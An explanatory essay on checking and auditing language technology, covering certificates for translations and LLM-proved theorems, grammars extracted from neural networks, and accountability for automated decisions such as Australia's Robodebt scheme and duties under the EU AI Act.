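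*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that produce a certificate with each output. A certificate is evidence that a simple checker, often a much shorter program, can use to confirm that this particular output is correct.

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the host has to trust it. A certifying program adds one of two things:

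- With a yes, it supplies a seating plan. The checker goes through the list of quarrels and confirms that each one is between guests at different tables.
- With a no, it names a ring of guests, odd in number, in which each has quarrelled with the next. Say Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cem, and Cem with Ann. If Ann sits at the first table, Ben must sit at the second and Cem at the first, next to Ann. The checker confirms that the quarrels are on the list and that the ring closes and has an odd length.

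The host only has to understand why such a ring rules out a seating plan. As McConnell and colleagues point out, the program may be too complicated for its users to understand. It could even be a neural network that guesses seating plans, since the checker would test each plan the same way. But the certificate doesn't show why the program chose this plan over another that also works.

Users still have to trust the checker. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports a flaw in a checker from LEDA, a software library that adopted certificates around 1995 after one of its programs gave wrong answers. The program being checked forms as many pairs as possible from a list of allowed pairs. The checker confirmed that no larger number of pairs was possible, but never tested whether the pairs were on the list. Researchers discovered this more than a decade later,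 when they tried to prove the checker correct. The checker has about 30 lines. The program has 330, and they estimated that proving it correct would take several person-years.

### A tree as the certificate for a translation

In *Explainable Machine Translation* (2017), the computer scientist Aarne Ranta applied this idea to machine translation. A translation has to be a valid sentence of the target language and mean the same as the original. Ranta proposed delivering each translation with a tree that represents the sentence's structure independently of any one language. The trees come from Grammatical Framework (GF), a programming language for writing grammars. A GF grammar defines one set of trees for all its languages and explicit rules for turning a tree into a sentence in each language.

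One of Ranta's examples starts with faulty English: "if a man owns a donkey it beats he". A parser trained on treebanks identifies "it" as the subject of "beats" and "he" as the object. Another program converts the result into this tree (slightly simplified):

```
AdvS
  SubjS if_Subj
    PredVP (a man_N)  (ComplV2 own_V2  (a donkey_N))
  PredVP   it_Pron    (ComplV2 beat_V2 he_Pron)
```

PredVP joins a subject to a verb phrase, ComplV2 joins a verb to its object, and SubjS and AdvS attach the "if" clause. The French rules turn this tree into "si un homme possède un âne il le bat", and the English rules turn it into "if a man owns a donkey it beats him". Ranta's checker is this back-translation, which a person who knows no French can compare with the original. The tree records only which pronoun is the object, and the English rules determine its form, here "him" rather than "he".

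The French sentence is a correct rendering of the tree, but it has a second meaning. "Homme" and "âne" are both masculine, so "il le bat" can also mean "he beats it". Ranta's remedy is to translate the tree into a logical formula as well:

(Πz : (Σx : man)(Σy : donkey) own(x, y)) beat(p(q(z)), p(z))

Here z stands for any case of a man x owning a donkey y. p(z) is the man and p(q(z)) is the donkey, so in every such case the donkey beats the man. The program can then replace the ambiguous pronoun and produce "si un homme possède un âne l'âne le bat", which makes clear that the donkey does the beating.

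### A wrong tree in perfect Swedish

Ranta labels each step of translation by how far one can rely on it:

| Step | Ranta's label |
|---|---|
| Recognise the words and their forms | Well understood |
| Parse the sentence | Uncertain |
| Work out its meaning | Highly uncertain |
| Represent the meaning in a form shared by all languages | Incomplete |
| Build the sentence and its word forms in the target language | Correct by construction |

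*Abstract Syntax as Interlingua* (Ranta, Angelov and colleagues, 2020) explains that parsing is uncertain because sentences are ambiguous and grammars are incomplete. The last step is reliable because it starts from a formal tree and follows fixed rules. "Correct by construction" therefore means that the output is correct relative to the tree, provided that the rules contain no mistakes.

The rules for the target language enforce agreement and word order whether or not the tree they receive is correct, so the output can be fluent and still mean something different from the source. Ranta shows this with a sentence from a customer review, "they know my order when I walk in the door". The Swedish output translates "my order" as "min ordning", which uses the word for order in the sense of tidiness or arrangement instead of "beställning", the word for an order in a restaurant.

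Back-translation doesn't reveal this error. The English rules turn the tree back into the customer's exact words, "they know my order when I walk in the door", because English uses one word for both senses. A better certificate would have separate entries for the two senses and show the user a description of the chosen one. Ranta and colleagues acknowledge that such shallow trees can guarantee grammatical output but not the right word senses.

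Deeper trees can fix the sense of every word in advance, but only for a limited subject. Ranta and colleagues mention one project with about 1,000 concepts for describing buildings and another with over 3,000 from European law. They estimate that translating any text a reader might come across would take millions of concepts.

### Checking which theorem an LLM proved

Since LLMs arrived, Ranta has moved the grammar to the other end of the process. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta 2026) describes Informath, a system that puts formal mathematics into ordinary language. A mathematician poses a problem in words, an LLM translates it into a formal language and looks for a proof, and a proof checker verifies the result. The proof serves as a certificate, so nobody needs to understand how the LLM found it.

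However, the LLM may have proved a different theorem from the one the mathematician had in mind, and the proof checker can't detect this. Informath therefore uses GF rules to turn the formal statement back into words. In one of Ranta's examples, a and c are odd integers, and the restated theorem ends with "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b." Suppose the LLM had written "for all even integers b" in the formal version. That theorem is trivially true, so the proof checker would accept a valid proof of it, but the mathematician would see the extra "even" in the restated theorem. An LLM could restate the theorem too, but as Ranta notes, it might introduce errors of its own.

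The wording also has to mean the same thing to every reader. Ranta asked people what "every number is not even" means and found that some took it to mean that not all numbers are even, and others that none are. Informath avoids such sentences.

A grammar-based system often has thousands of wordings to choose from for one statement, and ranks them by properties such as length and ambiguity. Ranta suggests that an LLM could do the ranking, because all the wordings are already known to be semantically correct. An opaque ranker is harmless here, but the rankers used on "Norwegian Mountain Museum" chose between readings with different meanings.

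The weak point is the table that links formal symbols to words. The entry for divisibility is:

```
Div : "#1 divides #2" | "#2 is divisible by #1"
```

If someone swapped the numbers in both phrases, Informath would restate "3 divides 6" as "6 divides 3". The system checks that each entry takes the right number and types of arguments, but a swap changes neither. Ranta reports first experiments in which an LLM writes such a table along with the proof, and insists that someone check the table independently. Checking a limited table is less work than checking everything an LLM might write, and readers can spot mistakes in it. For example, one sample entry in Ranta's paper reads "X is congruent to Y modulo X", but the formula next to it shows that the last letter should be Z.

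Informath handles statements better than proofs. Ranta describes its treatment of proofs as largely work in progress, so a mathematician can use it to confirm which statement an LLM proved but will often find the proof hard to follow.

### Rebuilding an LLM's sentences as derivations

Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency to Compositionality*, proposes adding derivations to ordinary text that an LLM has already written. The derivations use Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), in which every word has a category that determines what it can combine with. The analysis proceeds from left to right:

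| Text so far | Category | Meaning so far |
|---|---|---|
| John | NP | john |
| John loves | S/NP | λy. love(john, y) |
| John loves Mary | S | love(john, mary) |

S/NP means a sentence that still needs a noun phrase on its right. The expression λy. love(john, y) means "John loves y", with y still to be filled in. Pareschi sees a parallel with LLMs, which also work from left to right and, after "John loves", give a high probability to words that can start a noun phrase.

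Pareschi explicitly does not claim that an LLM computes this way, so the derivation can be used to audit the text but not the model. If a person and an LLM both write "John loves Mary", the sentence gets the same derivation even though they chose "Mary" for different reasons, so an auditor cannot learn from the derivation why the LLM wrote it.

The derivation does make the text's claims easier to check. Pareschi's example is "The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa", which passes the grammatical check. Its formula contains the claim aztec(zeus), which a program can check against a reference work that lists Zeus as Greek. Pareschi also reports a real error, in which a commercial LLM stated that Esau's brother was Elijah. The derivation would isolate the description "the brother of Esau", and looking it up in an encyclopedia would give Jacob.

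Looking up facts doesn't require a derivation, and other programs already split text into separate claims and check each one. But a derivation also records a claim's position in the sentence. "The system claimed that the brother of Esau was Elijah" is true, and a program that checked only "the brother of Esau was Elijah" would wrongly mark the sentence as false.

Pareschi calls the derivations auditable because every part of the formula comes from a word entry or a rule, with "no opaque inference" in between. That is true once each word has its category, but the current CCG parsers that Pareschi recommends use a neural network to assign the categories. An ambiguous sentence also yields several formulas. Pareschi suggests checking only claims that appear in all of the parser's best analyses, or weighting each analysis by the network's confidence in it. The procedure is still a proposal, with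 examples worked out by hand.

The proposal also covers program code, where the intended meaning is sometimes written down. In one example, a function in a financial contract should let only the owner change the minimum deposit, reject amounts that are too small, and record the change. An LLM's version omitted the last two. Pareschi writes a type for each version, listing its conditions and effects, and comparing the two types exposes both omissions. Such a type can still miss a serious flaw. In 2016, an attacker drained about a third of an investment fund called The DAO, whose contract made an outside call before updating its own records. All the types in such a contract can be correct, because the mistake is in the order of the steps.

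### Reading a grammar off a neural network

Another approach tries to replace the opaque model with a readable one. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars from neural networks by asking yes-or-no questions. One of these networks is a transformer that another researcher had trained to distinguish balanced strings of brackets, such as "(())", from unbalanced ones, such as "(()".

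Their program submits strings to the network, records whether it accepts each one, and builds a grammar that fits the answers. It then compares the grammar with the network on random examples. If the two disagree on one, the program revises the grammar and tests again. If they agree on all of them, it stops. The number of examples in the i-th test is:

n(i) = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

For the transformer, da Silva and Yovine set ε and δ to 0.05, so the first test uses 74 examples. With these settings, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the program's final grammar is wrong about more than 5 percent of such examples.

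This guarantee has a loophole. The method they started from records "no" for every unbalanced string without asking the network, so the guarantee covers the recorded answers and not the network's own. With this shortcut, the program needed 136 queries and arrived at the textbook grammar for balanced brackets, which has two rules and can be written like this (ε now stands for an empty string):

```
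S → ( S ) S
S → ε
```

Anyone who read this grammar would conclude that the network rejects "(()" and every other unbalanced string. When da Silva and Yovine changed the method so that it also tested unbalanced strings, the network accepted them in 9,535 of 12,001 queries. The string had too many closing brackets in 4,464 of these cases and too many opening brackets in 5,071. The network's error rate on unbalanced strings in general could be higher or lower, because the learning program chose the queries and could repeat them. As a control, they ran the method on 15 systems known to follow a grammar of this type and found no false acceptances in 24,228 queries about unbalanced strings.

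They also report that the grammars from the two versions of the method agreed on every balanced string in a sample. This compares the grammars with each other, so it doesn't show how well either one matches the network. The changed method also produced a fuller description that includes the network's mistakes, with 53 states and 259 rules instead of 2 of each. This description fits the network better but is much harder to read, even though most of its rules are duplicates or can never apply.

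The two-rule grammar is open to Rudin's objection to imitations when it is used to explain the network, but it would make an excellent checker. If the network accepts "(()", a program can test the string against the grammar and overrule the network. The grammar only has to be right about brackets to do this, whether or not it resembles the network.

### What a checker can confirm

A checker compares an output with something people wrote beforehand, such as a grammar, a list of types or a formal statement. Suppose a benefits office keeps its decisions in a database, and an LLM uses them to draft letters that include the sentence "You have 30 days to appeal".

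| Property | Can a certificate cover it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Yes | A checker rejects "You has 30 days to appeal" |
| Type | Yes | A checker rejects "You have 30 euros to appeal", because a deadline must be a length of time |
| Agreement with a stated meaning | Yes, if someone has stated the meaning formally | A checker rejects "60 days" when the database entry is 30 |
| Truth | No | The law changed last month and the database is out of date |
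| Relevance | No | The applicant had asked how to report a new address |
| Intent | No | The applicant wanted to complain about a caseworker, but the LLM recorded the request as an appeal |

The office can choose a better source, as Pareschi does with the reference work on gods, so that a letter that agrees with the source is more likely to be true. If the checker compares the letter with the current text of the law, it will catch the outdated deadline, but it will also pass on any mistake in its copy of that text.

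A checker can't test the letter for relevance or intent unless someone has formally stated what the applicant wanted, and nobody has. If the LLM turns the request into a formal statement, the checker can confirm only that the letter fits that statement, not that the statement is what the applicant wanted. A GF grammar could restate the formal statement in the applicant's own language, for example as "You want to appeal against a decision", but only the applicant can say whether it is right.

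## What does accountability need besides the ability to look inside?

The applicant's brother lent them the rent, but the benefits office's program recorded the applicant as the lender. To get this corrected, the applicant needs more than a readable entry for "lend". Someone at the office has to hear the complaint, explain the record and correct it. If they refuse, someone else must be able to make them do it.

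Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, such as an official or an agency, answers to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must face possible consequences, but these don't have to be formal penalties. In many countries, for example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, can't punish anyone, but parliament can act on the findings and put pressure on a minister.

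For Bovens, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information doesn't ensure that any particular forum examines it. If the benefits office put all 40,688 constructions of its grammar online, anyone could read them, but the office still wouldn't have answered to anyone. A derivation can be evidence when the office explains its conduct, but it can't justify that conduct, because it shows which constructions produced the record, not whether the office should have relied on that record without asking the applicant.

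### Publishing the rules

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that publishing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair. They discuss systems that decide, for example, whose taxes to audit or who gets a visa, and give several reasons why publication can fall short:

- Most people can't read code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do.
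- If a program learned its decision rule from data, the code reveals only the learning method.
- People can't tell whether the published rule is the one that decided their own case.
- A program that changes often may have a new rule by the time anyone has studied the old one.

A learned grammar avoids the second problem because its constructions are what the program learned, in readable form. The last two problems affect it as much as any other program. For example, an office could publish one version of its grammar and run another.

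Publication is often unnecessary because an agency can prove some things about a rule that it keeps secret. Kroll and colleagues want people to know that the agency applied the same rule to everyone and fixed it before it knew whom it would affect, a condition they call procedural regularity. With a cryptographic commitment, the agency computes a short code from its rule and publishes the code, which doesn't reveal the rule. If the agency later shows a judge a different rule, that rule's code won't match the published one. With a zero-knowledge proof, the agency can also show that the committed rule produced a particular decision without revealing the rule. A tax authority might prefer this, since tax cheats could adapt to a published list of warning signs.

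An agency can commit to a file of weights just as it can to a file of constructions. But an LLM usually picks its tokens at random. If it names the right lender in 99 runs out of 100, an official who wanted the other answer could rerun it until that answer appeared, and the record of the last run would look regular. Kroll and colleagues therefore require that nobody with an interest in the result can control the random inputs. An office could meet this condition by always taking the most probable token, or by committing to the random numbers in advance.

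Procedural regularity is a modest standard because, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, a bad rule can also be applied consistently. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination. Bias often comes from society rather than the code, so someone also has to measure how decisions affect different groups.

Kroll and colleagues still see value in looking inside a system. They call black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, the least powerful way to check one. Developers who can see the design can test the system in smaller and simpler pieces. A tester can examine a single construction in a grammar, which supports the case for grammars as long as the tester has access and someone acts on the results.

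### Seeing and knowing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. Some concern power, since exposing a corrupt practice may only make people more cynical if nobody can act on what they see. An organisation can also use disclosure to hide things, for instance by printing all its records on hundreds of reams of paper. Similarly, a company could comply fully with a court order by handing over the 45,000 entries in the English Resource Grammar's lexicon, but the judge would learn very little from them.

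Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it, and they count people and institutions as parts of the system. At the benefits office, an investigator would ask who chose the contractor, whether caseworkers are allowed to overrule the program, and what happens when an applicant objects. A wrong record does far less damage if a caseworker reads every letter before deciding.

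Ananny and Crawford's argument rests partly on the philosophical view that people achieve truth through relations rather than by revealing what was hidden. An auditor doesn't have to accept this view, because looking in a grammar's file settles whether the grammar links "explain" to a particular pattern. Ananny and Crawford also acknowledge that holding a system accountable may require access to its code.

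Opacity is also a poor excuse for avoiding accountability. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, and the 2017 article observes that deploying a system nobody can interpret is a design choice. A court can therefore ask an office why it chose an LLM, even if no one can explain the LLM's answer.

Accountability also needs people who ask questions. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. The audience for a construction grammar is small, because its readers need to know both the notation and PropBank's numbered roles. Most benefit applicants would need an expert to read it for them.

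### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover benefits that people had supposedly received in error since the financial year 2010–11. It relied on a rule so simple that anyone could apply it by hand, and involved neither a grammar nor an LLM.

The rule, called income averaging, took a person's earnings over a longer period and spread them evenly across its fortnights. The government then used the average to work out how much benefit the person should have received. Take someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and lived on benefits for the second half. Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and people lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $200 (the amounts are made up):

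```
Actual earnings while on benefits:  $0 per fortnight
Averaged earnings:                  $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 per fortnight
Supposed overpayment:               0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400 per fortnight
Supposed debt:                      13 × $400 = $5,200
```

This person owes nothing. The rule works for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits don't have them, as explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who examined averaging for the official inquiry. Students are a clear example, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

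The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the government to recipients. According to a passage of the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, compliance officers had previously examined a person's file and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to supply details to contradict the government's figure. If they didn't, they faced a debt and the prospect of an automatic 10 percent penalty, which would be another $520 in the example. Robodebt thus returned to an older form of accountability, in which people account to the authorities. Bovens traces accountability back to 1085, when William I of England made landowners account to the crown for their property, and notes that the authorities now have to account to citizens.

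The Robodebt Royal Commission found in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

A pilot began in April 2015, and by the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the government kept raising debts solely from averages until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel the debts based on averaging. SBS News'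 *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the government wrongly took $721 million from around 400,000 people.

Consequences for officials took longer still. In July 2023, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate and did not begin until April 2025. In March 2026, it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that one had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation of the scheme in 2017. The NACC referred neither to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

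In June 2026, a judge approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 victims of Robodebt, an average of $3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). Robodebt has cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

Anyone could have worked through the averaging rule with a pencil, so it met Lipton's strictest standard of transparency. It could also have met Kroll and colleagues' standard of procedural regularity if the government had announced it in advance and applied it to everyone alike. There were also several forums for holding the government to account, but the tribunal's rulings did not end the practice, and the Ombudsman received misleading answers. Much of the evidence about who was responsible came from outside the rule, and the Royal Commission had to reconstruct events from emails, briefs and other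 documents. An earlier settlement had not taken account of what the Commission later uncovered.

The case shows that a simple, explicit rule can do harm for years without anyone being held accountable. The rule's simplicity was still useful, because a person with payslips for each fortnight could prove that averaging had produced a false debt, and a lawyer could see that everyone with uneven earnings faced the same problem. If an LLM had produced the false debts, lawyers might have needed extensive tests to show that the errors had a common cause.

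### One error, five questions

Suppose an insurer uses a program to work out which vehicle caused a collision from accident reports. One report contains the sentence "It was the van that the bus hit". The program records that the van hit the bus, and the insurer rejects the van driver's claim.

In this invented case, an auditor investigates the error in two versions of the program, one built on a construction grammar and the other on an LLM. The grammar contains a faulty pattern that labels the phrase after "it was" as the hitter even when another subject follows. The learning program acquired this pattern from one wrongly annotated sentence.

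| Question | Construction grammar | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The trace shows which pattern gave "the van" the wrong role. Anyone with the same grammar, parser and settings can repeat the analysis. | A log can show the instructions, the report, the model version and the answer. The run is repeatable if the log also covers the random choices. |
| Why? | The pattern fitted and the search chose it. A count of 1 suggests an annotation mistake, but the grammar doesn't identify the sentence. | Specialists with the weights can try to trace the answer. Others can only vary the sentence and see what changes the result. |
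| Will it recur? | It can recur with any verb linked to the pattern, and the auditor can list these verbs. | The auditor can estimate how often from tests, but has no list of the sentences at risk. |
| Can someone fix it without side effects? | A maintainer can delete the pattern, but has to run other sentences to see what else changes. | A developer can change the instructions or retrain the model, but tests may miss new errors elsewhere. |
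| Who answers for it? | The trace doesn't settle this. | The log doesn't settle this. |

The grammar's greatest advantage is in the third row. If the pattern is linked to 30 verbs, the insurer can search its archive for reports that contain those verbs and reopen the claims that went wrong. With an LLM, the auditor has to rely on a sample. If the repaired model gets all 300 similar test sentences right, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent (by a standard rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of tests). That could still mean up to about 1,000 errors in 100,000 such reports, and nobody would know which reports to check.

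This advantage disappears if the neural parser caused the error, because the auditor then has no list of the other sentences the parser would misread.

Several parties could be responsible for the mistake in the grammar, including the annotators, the developers of the learning program, the contractor who sold it and the insurer. A trace would help a court divide the blame among them. But the insurer rejected the claim, so the van driver can reasonably expect the insurer to explain the decision, whichever program it used. The law and the insurance contract determine whether the insurer has to explain it and whether a court or regulator can overturn it.

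### What auditing research leaves out

Combining neural networks with explicit rules could improve some of these answers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) review research on such combinations in medicine, finance and other areas where errors do serious harm in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*. They ask whether a system allows verification (proving that it obeys a rule), traceability (reconstructing how it reached a decision) and correction (changing its behaviour without full retraining).

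These correspond roughly to the first four of the auditor's questions. The fifth has no counterpart because Guo and colleagues define auditing as a technical capability of the system. Their definition also requires a "glass box", so their finding that purely neural systems are unsuited to auditing is unsurprising.

A system that uses a neural network to turn input into symbols, then applies explicit rules to them, gets high ratings for traceability and correction but a low one for verification. A construction grammar that depends on a neural parser has a similar design. An auditor can tell whether the network or a rule went wrong, but can't prove that the network will recognise its input correctly next time.

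Guo and colleagues advocate this approach, but they also identify several gaps in it:

- Benchmarks mainly measure whether answers are right. There are no standard measures of whether a recorded chain of reasoning matches what the system actually computed.
- Explicit knowledge goes out of date. If the law changes and nobody updates the rules, the system will give clear explanations based on the old law.
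- Properties that hold for each of several AI agents may not hold when the agents work together, and nobody has solved the problem of verifying the combination.
- People can sometimes contest their own decisions, but methods for groups to challenge a pattern of decisions are underdeveloped.

Robodebt illustrates the last gap. People won their cases at the tribunal, but the government kept sending the same kind of debt notice to others.

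On public services, Guo and colleagues draw on interviews that Schmude and colleagues held with 14 experts on AI regulation. They distinguish explaining how a system works from explaining why a decision is appropriate under legal and ethical standards. Explicit rules help with the second kind of explanation if they state the grounds for a decision, because a person can then dispute how the office interpreted a rule. A grammar's rules cover only language, so an applicant could object that "me" is the borrower in "My brother lent me the rent", but no rule in the grammar covers who deserves help with the rent.

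Guo and colleagues also report that clinicians' trust rose from about 67 to 94 percent when explanations used explicit medical knowledge. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's coefficients were often worse at correcting the model when it made a serious error.

### Who gets to look

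Only people with access to an explicit system can inspect it. In Wisconsin, a judge cited scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had calculated the scores, because the method was a trade secret. Gyan is also proprietary, so it raises a similar problem.

An LLM with public weights can be more open in practice than a closed grammar. Researchers can download it, test it without the developer's permission, trace some of its answers with attribution graphs and publish what they find. They can also keep a copy, so the developer can't silently replace the version they tested. Outsiders see only the results of a closed grammar, so they don't benefit from its rules being easy to read.

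| System | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Published grammar | Read the constructions, replay analyses, test edits |
| Closed grammar | Test outputs, if the owner allows it |
| LLM with public weights | Test at will, study activations, test edits |
| LLM available only as a service | Test outputs, as long as the provider keeps the version available |

Outsiders need more than public weights. Developers often keep the training text private, and someone auditing the insurer would also need its logs and the instructions it gave the model. Published grammars can have gaps too, such as the training collections that licences prevent Van Eecke and Beuls from sharing. A court or regulator could instead examine a secret grammar on behalf of the people it affects, and in Bovens's terms this would do more for accountability than a published one that nobody reads.

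### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This includes machine learning and systems that draw inferences from knowledge encoded by people. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically using rules defined solely by people.

A learned construction grammar clearly falls under this definition. A hand-written one probably does too, because the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines list classical language processing based on grammatical knowledge as an example of AI. A fixed formula such as Robodebt's averaging rule would probably fall outside the Act, although that rule harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

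The strictest duties depend on what a system is used for, and readable systems are not exempt. High-risk uses include deciding whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. Developers must design high-risk systems to log events automatically, and must provide instructions that help users interpret the output. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

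The benefits office's grammar might be exempt from these duties. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk, and its preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. Extracting who paid whom from letters fits that example, but the office would struggle to argue that the risk is insignificant if a wrong record can leave an applicant unable to pay rent. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

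The high-risk duties have also been delayed by an amendment in force since July 27, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models, including LLMs, have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of the training content.

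EU data protection law applies to automated decisions about people whether or not the system counts as AI. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of the SCHUFA judgment which says that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that gave someone a complete derivation would therefore still have to explain it in terms they could understand.
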